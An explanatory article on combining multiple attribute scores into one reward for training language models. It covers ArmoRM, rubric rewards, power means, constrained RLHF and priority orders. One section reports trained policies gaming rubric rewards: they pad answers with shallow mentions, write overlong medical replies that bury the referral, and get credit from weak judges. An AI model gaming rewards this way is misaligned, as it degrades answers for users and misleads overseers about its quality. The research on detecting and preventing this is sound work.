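| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | Shares UltraFeedback's instruction following |

Wang, Xiong and colleagues rescaled all the ratings to lie between 0 and 1. They kept HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings separate from UltraFeedback's because people rated the HelpSteer answers and GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback answers, under different guidelines. Each answer has only some of the 19 ratings, so the training loss skips the missing ones.

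The underlying network is an existing 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model, which the researchers froze. They ran the answers through it, saved the hidden states, and fitted the linear heads by ordinary regression on a CPU. Because the network is frozen, the extra ratings can only help extract information already in its hidden states.

The second stage trains the gate, a small network that reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and outputs a number $z_k$ for each head, which a softmax function turns into a weight:

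$$g_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad R(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, r'_k(x,y)$$

Here $r'_k$ is the score from head $k$ after a correction for verbosity. Softmax weights are never negative and always sum to one. For example, with three heads, outputs of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

No dataset states what the weights should be, so the gate has to learn them from people's and models' choices between answers. The researchers used Bradley-Terry training on ten preference datasets with almost a million pairs in total, and changed only the gate and a scaling factor $\beta$:

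$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)]\big)$$

If the preferred answers to dangerous requests are usually refusals, training will tend to raise the safety head's weight for such prompts, because this widens the refusals' lead in score over the rejected answers. The scaling factor $\beta$, which starts at 100, is needed because averages of scores between 0 and 1 lie close together. With $\beta = 100$, a gap of 0.02 gives a predicted preference of 88%, compared with 50.5% without scaling.

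A weighted sum of linear heads is equivalent to one linear head only when the weights are fixed. ArmoRM uses a gated sum, whose weights change with the prompt, so Nadaf warns against treating any single direction in the hidden state as the model's reward.

The gate also makes scores harder to compare between prompts. On ArmoRM's scale, the average HelpSteer answer would get about 0.76 for coherence and 0.39 for complexity. If the gate moves weight from complexity to coherence for one prompt, most answers to that prompt score higher, even though they are no better. A fixed cut-off is therefore as unreliable here as it is with Bradley-Terry scores.

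### What the RewardBench gain compares

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, and the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its frozen network scored 83.6. These averages include a fifth category of older test sets at half weight. On the four main categories alone, ArmoRM scored 90.8 and the Bradley-Terry model scored 84.7.

| Category | ArmoRM | Bradley-Terry model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 99.4 | −2.5 |
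| Harder chat | 76.8 | 65.1 | +11.7 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 | +4.4 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 | +10.9 |
| Older test sets | 74.3 | 74.9 | −0.6 |

ArmoRM's overall gain could come from its 19 attribute heads fitted to new ratings, its correction for verbosity, or its gate trained on a large set of preferences. Wang, Xiong and colleagues take the gain as evidence that both the heads and the gate work, but the comparison does not separate their effects. The gate's training set includes 80,000 pairs from a mathematics dataset and 50,000 pairs about code, which could account for much of the gain in reasoning even if the weights hardly varied between prompts.

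A cleaner test would keep the same heads and correction but fit one fixed set of weights to the same pairs. The ArmoRM paper doesn't include this comparison. The closest is in the ENCORE experiments, where a learned gate beat equal weights by only half a point. But all ten of ENCORE's rules concern safety, so there is less to gain from shifting weight among them than between, say, safety and code style.

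### Correcting for verbosity

Most of ArmoRM's attribute scores rise with verbosity, so any non-negative mix of them would favour long answers. NVIDIA could counter this by giving verbosity a negative weight, but a softmax gate can't produce one. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores before applying the gate:

$$r'_k = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

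They choose each $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score has zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. With the ordinary Pearson correlation, this means setting the covariance to zero:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, r_{\text{verbosity}}) - \lambda_k \mathrm{Var}(r_{\text{verbosity}}) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda_k = \rho_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{verbosity}}}$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the attribute's correlation with verbosity, and the $\sigma$ terms are standard deviations. The right multiple therefore depends on the reference data. NVIDIA's Wang and colleagues published the statistics needed to work it out for the human helpfulness ratings in both of their datasets:

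| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of helpfulness with verbosity | 0.2555 | 0.0600 |
| Standard deviation of helpfulness | 0.9793 | 1.2703 |
| Standard deviation of verbosity | 0.9287 | 0.7571 |
| Multiple to subtract | 0.27 | 0.10 |

This difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose a long answer scores 3.5 for helpfulness and 4 for verbosity, and a short one scores 3.0 and 1. The short answer wins 2.73 to 2.42 with the HelpSteer multiple, but the long one wins 3.10 to 2.90 with the HelpSteer2 multiple.

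ArmoRM's own multiples also differ, because its researchers used UltraFeedback as the reference dataset and measured Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values. UltraFeedback has no verbosity ratings, so ArmoRM's own head had to supply the verbosity scores, and any errors in those scores carry over into the correction.

Zero correlation with length is also not the same as zero bias. Some of the link between length and helpfulness is legitimate, since a longer answer may include facts that a shorter one leaves out. The correction removes this legitimate part along with the bias. Extra length may have been more useful in HelpSteer, where answers averaged only 497 characters, compared with 1,493 in HelpSteer2. An average of zero can also hide a bias towards length on some prompts and against it on others. The correlation may return as a policy learns to write different kinds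 of answers.

### How much the weights explain

Wang, Xiong and colleagues present ArmoRM as an interpretable reward model. In their example, a developer finds that 60% of an answer's score comes from its length and 40% from its helpfulness, and changes the model to score helpfulness alone. ArmoRM makes this kind of breakdown possible because anyone can print its 19 scores and their weights.

The weights can be puzzling, however. In an example on the model page for RLHFlow's *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, a user asks for synonyms for "beautiful". After the verbosity correction, the weights largest in magnitude are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity (negative because of the correction) and 0.079 for instruction following. It's unclear why code complexity counts for more than twice as much as instruction following when the request has nothing to do with code.

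One possible explanation is that the gate is trained only to rank answers correctly. If several heads give similar scores to ordinary text, weight can move between them with little effect on the ranking, as with helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, and little in training favors the weights that make most sense to a person. The "code complexity" head may also respond to some general quality of the answer when there is no code.

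The gate is as hard to interpret as an ordinary reward model. It has about six million parameters, compared with fewer than 80,000 across all 19 heads. A developer can see that the gate gave safety a low weight on one prompt, but not why, or what weight it will give safety on the next. If someone phrased a dangerous request as a chemistry exercise, the gate might weight the attributes as it would for an ordinary exercise, and a developer would notice the mistake only by checking the weights for that prompt.

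The heads are another weak point. A readable weight on "correctness" explains little if the head doesn't measure correctness, and the RM-Bench results for NVIDIA's model give some reason to doubt that such heads do. In the synonyms example, ArmoRM's heads predicted 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3 for the five HelpSteer attributes, reasonably close to the human ratings of 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2. But one ordinary answer can't show whether the heads' scores would drop for a fluent answer that contains a mistake.

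*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, adds that ArmoRM can explain its scores only in terms of its predefined objectives. For example, ArmoRM has no head for condescension, so its breakdown can't show that people dislike an answer because it is condescending.

### Rubrics written for each prompt

A rubric avoids this last limit by giving each prompt its own criteria as well as its own weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used language models to write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The models worked from a reference answer and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, GPT-4o-mini judged the policy's answers. In the version with explicit weights, it decided whether each criterion held ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and the reward was

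$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which count when the answer avoids them.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full correction is 780 mEq, but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq, for safety. The rubric has two essential criteria (the right formula and the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends 400 mEq but meets every other criterion scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81. An answer with the right dose that leaves out the calculation steps and the optional remark about base deficit also scores 0.81. A weighted sum can therefore give an answer with a dangerous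 dose the same score as one with a safe dose and a brief explanation, even when the criteria are written for that question.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several kinds of reward and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that doctors wrote rubrics for. The best rubric method improved on a judge that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10 by up to 31% in relative terms, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A generic rubric, the same for every prompt, did worse than the prompt-specific ones. A separate experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations helps to show where the gain came from:

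| Reward used in training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |

A reference answer helped the judge about as much as a rubric written without one. A rubric based on a reference answer helped more than either.

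There is therefore fairly good evidence for prompt-specific criteria but only weak evidence for prompt-specific weights. In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating without an explicit weighted sum, so the balance between criteria is not visible. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked some criteria as more important than others, the HealthBench score was 38.8%, compared with 37.2% with the labels.

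Rubrics have since spread to questions with checkable answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes their use in mathematics, where they can penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result.

### How policies exploit rubrics

A policy can exploit a rubric either by fooling the judge or by meeting the criteria in ways that make the answer worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by having three stronger models check the judge's decisions. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge in medical training, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early on and 65% later. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was to credit an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

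Using the stronger judge didn't fix the problems with the rubric itself. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

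Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics concentrate on what to include. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check its truth or forbid something carried 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but can hardly list every way it might mislead or ramble. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't train a policy with a different balance of criteria. The explanation does fit the results, and it implies that prompt-specific criteria can bring back the length bias that ArmoRM's correction was meant to remove.

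*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. After a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on medical rubrics, its HealthBench score for coverage, based on criteria written for each conversation, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score for appropriateness, based on separate criteria that doctors had agreed on, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, including one against burying the referral in verbose text.

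The incentive was visible before training. When the researchers edited the original model's answers to mention a relevant item without analysing it, the reward rose by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy can therefore gain more from adding such mentions than it loses by leaving out the most important advice.

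Shortening the answers by 42% didn't restore appropriateness, but changing how the criteria combine helped. Keeping the wording but giving credit only if every criterion in a group held recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, which fits the success of the overall rating in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The full method, ProRubric, also cancels a group's credit if the answer commits a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 35.0 for coverage and 36.8 for appropriateness, beating the weighted sum on both, but the untrained model's cautious answers still scored far higher on appropriateness.

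Other researchers keep the weighted sum and try to make it harder to exploit. For questions about images, *V-Rubrics* (2026) adds a veto, so that an answer with a confirmed pitfall loses its credit for everything else. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria and reweights groups of them during training, in response to the policy's mistakes. With a method like MetaRubric's, the same answer to the same prompt can earn different rewards at different stages, so a rising reward does not by itself show that the policy has improved.

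## What a weighted sum assumes, and the alternatives to it

A weighted sum lets a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on another. This is how a rubric could give a dangerous dose of sodium bicarbonate the same reward as a safe dose with less explanation. Changing the weights alters how much of one attribute makes up for another, but unless the weights are extreme, some amount always does. Adding is the right rule if four premises hold:

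1. The listed attributes cover everything that matters about an answer.
2. Each scale has meaningful intervals, so the step from 0 to 1 measures as large an improvement as the step from 3 to 4.
3. The value of one attribute does not depend on the level of another.
4. One exchange rate holds throughout, so a point of correctness is always worth the same number of points of brevity.

### Testing the premises

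The five HelpSteer attributes leave out harm. Clear and accurate instructions for building a bomb could score 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. A safety attribute would fill this gap, but any other rule for combining the scores would need one too, so an incomplete list of attributes is not a problem specific to weighted sums.

A weighted sum also needs the intervals between ratings to be meaningful, which is a stronger requirement because ratings are ordered labels. Suppose one answer scores 4 for correctness and 1 for coherence, and another scores 3 for both. With equal weights, the second answer wins by 6 to 5. If the top level of correctness ("no errors") were numbered 6 instead of 4, the first answer would win by 7 to 6, even though the annotators' judgments were the same.

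A weighted sum assumes that attributes don't interact, which is false for brevity and correctness. People asking for the capital of Australia would rather read "Canberra" than four paragraphs that reach the same answer. If the answer given is "Sydney", its brevity is worth almost nothing to them. A weighted sum adds the same bonus for brevity in both cases.

Multi-attribute utility theory makes this premise exact. In the standard text, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa call a group of attributes preferentially independent of the rest if people rank outcomes that differ only within the group in the same order, whatever the fixed levels of the other attributes. If this holds for every group, and at least three attributes matter, then under some technical conditions such as continuity there is a value function of the form

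$$V = \sum_k v_k(r_k)$$

that gives the same ranking as the people. (With only two attributes, the result requires a further condition.) Each $v_k$ can be a curve. A weighted sum is the special case in which every curve is a straight line, $v_k(r_k) = w_k r_k$, and this is where the premises about intervals and exchange rates come in.

Policy training needs even more than a correct ranking, because it maximises an average over many answers. The condition for adding is then additive independence, which means that people's preferences between gambles depend only on how often each level of each attribute occurs, and not on which levels occur together. Consider two policies:

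| Policy | Half of its answers | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| A | Right and long | Wrong and short |
| B | Right and short | Wrong and long |

Both policies are right half the time and short half the time, so every weighted sum gives them the same average reward. But most users would prefer B, because its short answers are the correct ones.

A weighted sum also assumes a constant exchange rate between attributes, which is hard to believe. Under NVIDIA's weights for its 70-billion-parameter model, a one-point gain in correctness offsets a two-point increase in verbosity, whatever the starting scores. A reader might accept that much extra text to fix the main error in an answer, but not to fix the spelling of a minor name.

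### Why no weights select the balanced answer

Even people who accept one exchange rate may be surprised by what a weighted sum can't select. Suppose three answers get these scores for accuracy and clarity:

| Answer | Scores | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but unreadable | (4, 0) | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Clear but false | (0, 4) | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
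| Passable on both | (1.8, 1.8) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The passable answer loses under any non-negative weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, unless both are zero. The two lopsided answers score $4w_1$ and $4w_2$, which average $2(w_1+w_2)$, so at least one of them scores that much or more. The passable answer scores only $1.8(w_1+w_2)$. Under the minimum, it ranks first by a wide margin.

Plotting the answers with accuracy on one axis and clarity on the other shows why. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Raising the sum moves the line outward without turning it, and the last answers it touches always include a corner of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around the answers. The passable answer isn't a corner, because it lies just inside the line segment joining the other two, whose midpoint is (2, 2). If it were at (2.2, 2.2), it would be a corner, and with weights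 that add up to 1, any accuracy weight between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it.

All three answers are on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. So a weighted sum can miss part of the front, no matter how finely a developer varies the weights.

A policy that tosses a coin to choose between the two lopsided answers averages 2 for accuracy and 2 for clarity, which beats the passable answer on both. Policies that mix answers in different proportions can reach every average inside the hull, and each point on its outer edge maximises some weighted sum. Someone who cares only about average scores therefore loses nothing by using weights. But each user reads a single answer, and the coin toss always produces one that is unreadable or false. The minimum of the policy's average scores is 2, but the average of its answers' minimum scores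 is 0, so a rule meant to protect individual readers has to be applied to each answer before averaging.

The usual KL penalty weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it. The ideal policy picks each answer with probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{R/\lambda}$, where $R$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. If the three answers start out equally likely and $\lambda$ is 1, the policy gives the passable answer 29% of the time under equal weights and 75% of the time under the minimum.

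### Minimums and power means

The average and the minimum are two members of one family, the power means:

$$M_p = \Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $K$ is the number of attributes and the scores are positive. At $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at $p=-1$ it is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Lower values of $p$ make weak scores count for more:

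| Scores | $p=1$ | $p=0.5$ | Geometric mean | $p=-1$ | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.9, 0.5) | 2.20 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| (2.0, 2.0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A developer can favour balance without going as far as the minimum. In the example with the passable answer, any $p$ between 0 and about 0.87 is enough.

An advantage of the minimum is that its rankings don't change when all the scales are stretched in the same way. But it only works if a 3 on one attribute means the same as a 3 on another, which isn't true of the HelpSteer attributes. HelpSteer2 answers score much lower on average for complexity than for coherence, so the lowest of the five scores would often be complexity or verbosity. Training would then push the policy towards harder words or longer answers.

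The minimum is also sensitive to noise. If one of five attribute heads scores an answer 2 points too low, an equal-weight average falls by 0.4, while the minimum can fall by the full 2 points. An attribute that even people rate inconsistently, such as coherence, could then decide the reward by mistake. (Taking the minimum over several copies of one reward model is a different technique, meant to resist reward hacking.)

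Using the minimum score as the reward also loses training signal, because improving any attribute except the weakest leaves the reward unchanged. If every answer to a hard question gets 0 for correctness, all the rewards are 0 and the policy can't learn from the answers' differences in clarity. The geometric mean has the same problem when any score is 0, but when all the scores are above 0, improving any of them raises the reward.

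Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, tested a hard rule against a softer one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to split sentences into separate claims, which another model then checks against evidence. The checker estimates the probability $p_i$ that the evidence supports each claim. Under the hard rule, a sentence counts as supported only if every probability reaches a threshold, or in other words if the minimum does. The reward is 1 if this verdict matches the true label and 0 if it doesn't. The soft rule takes the geometric mean $\bar p$ of the probabilities and pays

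$$1 - (\bar p - \ell)^2$$

where the label $\ell$ is 1 for a supported sentence and 0 for an unsupported one. Suppose a supported sentence yields claims with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the hard rule pays nothing, and it still pays nothing if the policy rewrites the last claim so that its probability rises to 0.4. The soft reward rises from 0.68 to 0.90, so the policy can learn that it is getting closer.

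The soft rule gave better results. On a set of biographies, verification scored 72.71 with the soft reward and 70.86 with the hard one, measured by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. On FELM, a test of general knowledge, the scores were 64.94 and 58.94, but the untrained model scored higher than both, at 68.57. Magomere and colleagues also replaced a pass-or-fail verdict with a graded one in the soft reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. The experiment combines claims within a sentence rather than attributes of an answer, so it supports the point about training signals more than any particular $p$ for an attribute-based reward model.

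### Saturating transforms

Another approach keeps the sum but bends each score first, so that an attribute stops earning much once it is good enough. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a transform for Bradley-Terry scores. (They are yet another team, separate from NVIDIA's and ArmoRM's.) For each attribute they choose a reference answer that counts as good enough, with score $r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)$, and use the reward

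$$u(x,y) = \sum_k \log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma$ of the difference is the probability that people prefer the answer to the reference on that attribute. Adding the logarithms across attributes is equivalent to multiplying these probabilities. If the judgements on different attributes are independent for a given prompt and answer, the product is the probability that people prefer the answer to the reference on all of them, so the sum works like a logical "and".

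In an example from the paper, one answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both attributes, and another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Each answer's raw Bradley-Terry scores sum to 4.39. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so training on the transformed reward favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

The transform also limits the reward for improving an answer that is already good. With a KL weight of 1, raising the probability of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies an answer's likelihood by about 10 under the raw score, but only by 1.01 after the transform. This should help against reward hacking, because a small reward model can hardly distinguish two such answers. Subtracting the reference score also cancels the arbitrary per-prompt offsets in Bradley-Terry scores.

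Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, each with 220 million parameters, on Anthropic's preference data. They used these to train a small PaLM 2 policy with PPO and to do best-of-n sampling with up to 191 answers. For comparison, they tried weighted sums with nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the best. An answer won if a larger reward model scored it above the original policy's median on both attributes. The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum at every level of KL divergence. The gap was largest at high divergence, where the policy trained on raw scores had started to exploit the reward models. Best-of-n sampling and lightly trained policies also showed a gain, and because reward hacking is limited in those cases, the "and" effect is the more likely cause there.

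The test suits the method because it measures whether an answer scores above the median on both attributes. For best-of-n sampling, the reference scores were those same medians, as estimated for the small reward models. Someone who would accept a less harmless answer in exchange for a much more helpful one might judge the policies differently.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing the reference. If the scores in the table of three answers were Bradley-Terry scores, the transform would give:

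| Reference score | Lopsided answers | Passable answer | Lead of the passable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.13 | −0.04 | 0.09 |
| 2 | −2.25 | −1.60 | 0.66 |
| 6 | −8.13 | −8.43 | −0.30 |

With a low reference, every answer counts as good enough, and the differences between scores nearly vanish. With a high one, all the scores fall where the curve is almost straight, so the method turns back into a plain sum and the passable answer loses again. In the experiments, applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 on every prompt did worse than using the raw score. Lowering the reference for one attribute also shifts effort to the other, so developers have to set priorities through the references, which is another form of choosing weights.

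The independence assumption can also fail. If a single fact makes an answer both helpful and dangerous, the judgements of helpfulness and safety may depend on each other in ways the separate scores don't show.

### Constraints with learned multipliers

For safety, many developers would sooner set a limit than an exchange rate. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. Their annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learned the harmlessness rankings together with the labels, which gave its scale a meaningful zero, with harmful answers above it and harmless ones below. If $J_R$ is the policy's average reward, $J_C$ its average cost and $d$ a safety margin, the problem is

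$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) + d \le 0$$

To solve it, they introduce a multiplier $\mu \ge 0$ and train the policy to maximise $J_R - \mu\,(J_C + d)$. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once the policy is within it, so at any moment the policy is learning from a weighted sum. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, divides the objective by $1+\mu$ so that the weights on reward and cost add up to 1. A multiplier of 0.25 puts 80% of the weight on reward, and a multiplier of 3 puts 25% on reward.

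Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this method to Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also judged the final model more helpful. These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because the researchers also collected new preferences in every round and added prompts from deliberate attacks. A more direct comparison replaced the multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one quality but made the other worse. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but improved the model less than the learned multiplier in GPT-4 evaluations.

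This result is a little puzzling, because a constraint can't reach any outcome that some fixed weight couldn't. The limit applies to averages, and policies can mix answers, so the set of achievable averages is convex. With a KL penalty, an ideal optimiser using the final multiplier as a fixed weight would arrive at exactly the same policy. The advantage must therefore come from finding a good weight during training, perhaps one between those the researchers tried, or from the path that training takes.

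A more serious drawback of limiting the average is that a policy can meet the limit even when a tenth of its answers are very harmful. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues started from the requirement that every answer be safe, but relaxed it to a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit. Its method, HC-RLHF, aims to meet the limit with high probability.

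Other methods handle the limit differently. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO solves the problem with supervised learning. The paper's own method applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty.

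Constraints can also stop training from raising an attribute score past the point where the score is reliable. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, 2023) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a real person's reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. As either reward rose, an independent measure of quality and diversity improved at first and then declined. They call this turning point a proxy point. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of proxy points differed from those found for each reward alone.

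Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting model while holding each reward $J_i$ at its proxy point $\theta_i$:

$$\max_\pi \; -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) = \theta_i \text{ for every } i$$

Because the target is an equality, a multiplier can become negative and push a reward back down. This method scored higher than PPO with fixed weights, even though both had ten preliminary runs, used to tune PPO's weights and to find this method's proxy points. It also held up better when training ran three times as long. Moving the thresholds by 10% in either direction made the final policy worse.

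That sensitivity matters because finding a proxy point requires access to something close to the true objective. Moskovitz and colleagues could compute theirs automatically, but a developer would have to keep asking people. The team also searched for the thresholds within a single training run, although with only two rewards and a small range of plausible values. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a reward model based on a language model. It located the proxy point by comparing the reward model's scores with a gold model's over several runs, and used the most cautious estimate.

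A floor works in the same way as a ceiling. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, maximise one attribute while keeping the others above minimum levels. Their method, MOPO, learns directly from pairwise choices:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[\,p(y \succ y')\,] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\,q_k(y \succ y')\,] \ge b_k$$

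Here $p$ is the probability that people prefer the policy's answer $y$ to a comparison answer $y'$ on the main attribute, $q_k$ is the same probability for another attribute, $b_k$ is its floor, and $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty.

The MOPO paper motivates its approach with toy problems in which a policy takes a number $x$ and outputs a number $y$, both between 0 and 1. It reports that policies trained on weighted sums miss large parts of the Pareto front. In one problem the rewards are $(x+y)^2$ and $\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$. A larger $y$ raises the first and lowers the second, so every $y$ is on the front. But any weighted sum of the two curves upward in $y$ and is highest at 0 or 1, so no weights select anything in between. A floor on the logarithmic reward can select any value. In the other problem, with rewards $e^x+\sqrt{y}-y$ and $-\sin x - y^2$, the weighted sum curves downward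 and suitable weights select every point on the front. The restriction of weighted sums to the convex hull therefore can't explain why the trained policies missed points there. The floor in these toy problems applies to each output, whereas MOPO applies it to an average, so a policy trained with MOPO could meet it by mixing extreme answers.

The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model with three attributes. MODPO is a weighted-sum method, and PARM is a single model that takes the user's weights as input.

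| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO beat the weighted sum on all three attributes but was less harmless than PARM. Setting both a lower and an upper limit on length is a natural way to treat verbosity. Agnihotri and colleagues did this in a separate test, and the average length stayed within the range while helpfulness improved.

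The floors in the main experiments can fall during training, so they don't guarantee a fixed minimum. Nobody knew good values in advance, so MOPO regularly resets each floor to a fraction of what an earlier version of the policy achieved. With a fraction of 0.9, a policy that fell to its floor every time could lose 41% of its original level after five updates without breaking a constraint. A user who needs a particular standard of safety would have to keep the floor constant instead.

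### Strict priority orders

A lexicographic rule ranks answers by the most important attribute and uses the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary does with letters. On whole-number ratings from 0 to 4, a weighted sum can do this exactly. With weights of 25, 5 and 1 on three attributes, a one-point lead on the top attribute adds 25, while the other two can contribute at most 24. But predicted scores aren't whole numbers, so two answers almost never tie, and under a strict rule the lower attributes would hardly ever count. Practical methods therefore need a threshold above which an attribute is good enough and the next one is considered.

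The method that Jang and colleagues propose, lexicographic distillation, starts by training a specialist model for each attribute or group of attributes. A student model then writes answers, and the method checks each answer against the attributes in order of priority. A pass-or-fail attribute such as correctness needs attention if the answer fails. A graded attribute needs attention if the answer scores below the average of the student's answers to the same prompt. If $g_i = 1$ means that attribute $i$ needs attention, the student learns from the specialist for attribute

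$$k^* = \min\{\,i : g_i(x,y) = 1\,\}$$

and the method leaves the answer alone if no attribute needs attention. So a wrong answer never goes to the conciseness specialist, however long it is.

The chosen specialist might still recommend words that a higher-priority specialist would avoid. At each token, the method represents a specialist's advice as a vector of changes to the student's log-probabilities. If the chosen advice $d$ points partly against the advice $\Delta_c$ of a higher-priority specialist, the method removes the opposing part:

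$$d \leftarrow d - \frac{\min(\langle d, \Delta_c\rangle,\, 0)}{\|\Delta_c\|^2}\,\Delta_c$$

For example, if $d$ is (2, −1) and $\Delta_c$ is (0, 1), the result is (2, 0).

Jang and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter model on three sets of competition mathematics problems. The weighted sums in this table use GDPO's separate normalisation.

| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
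|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.711 | 0.719 | 0.785 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.559 | 0.640 | 0.886 |
| Sum, correctness favoured 5 to 1 | 0.607 | 0.673 | 0.862 |
| Sum, correctness favoured 25 to 1 | 0.700 | 0.717 | 0.810 |
| Correctness gate | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.799 |
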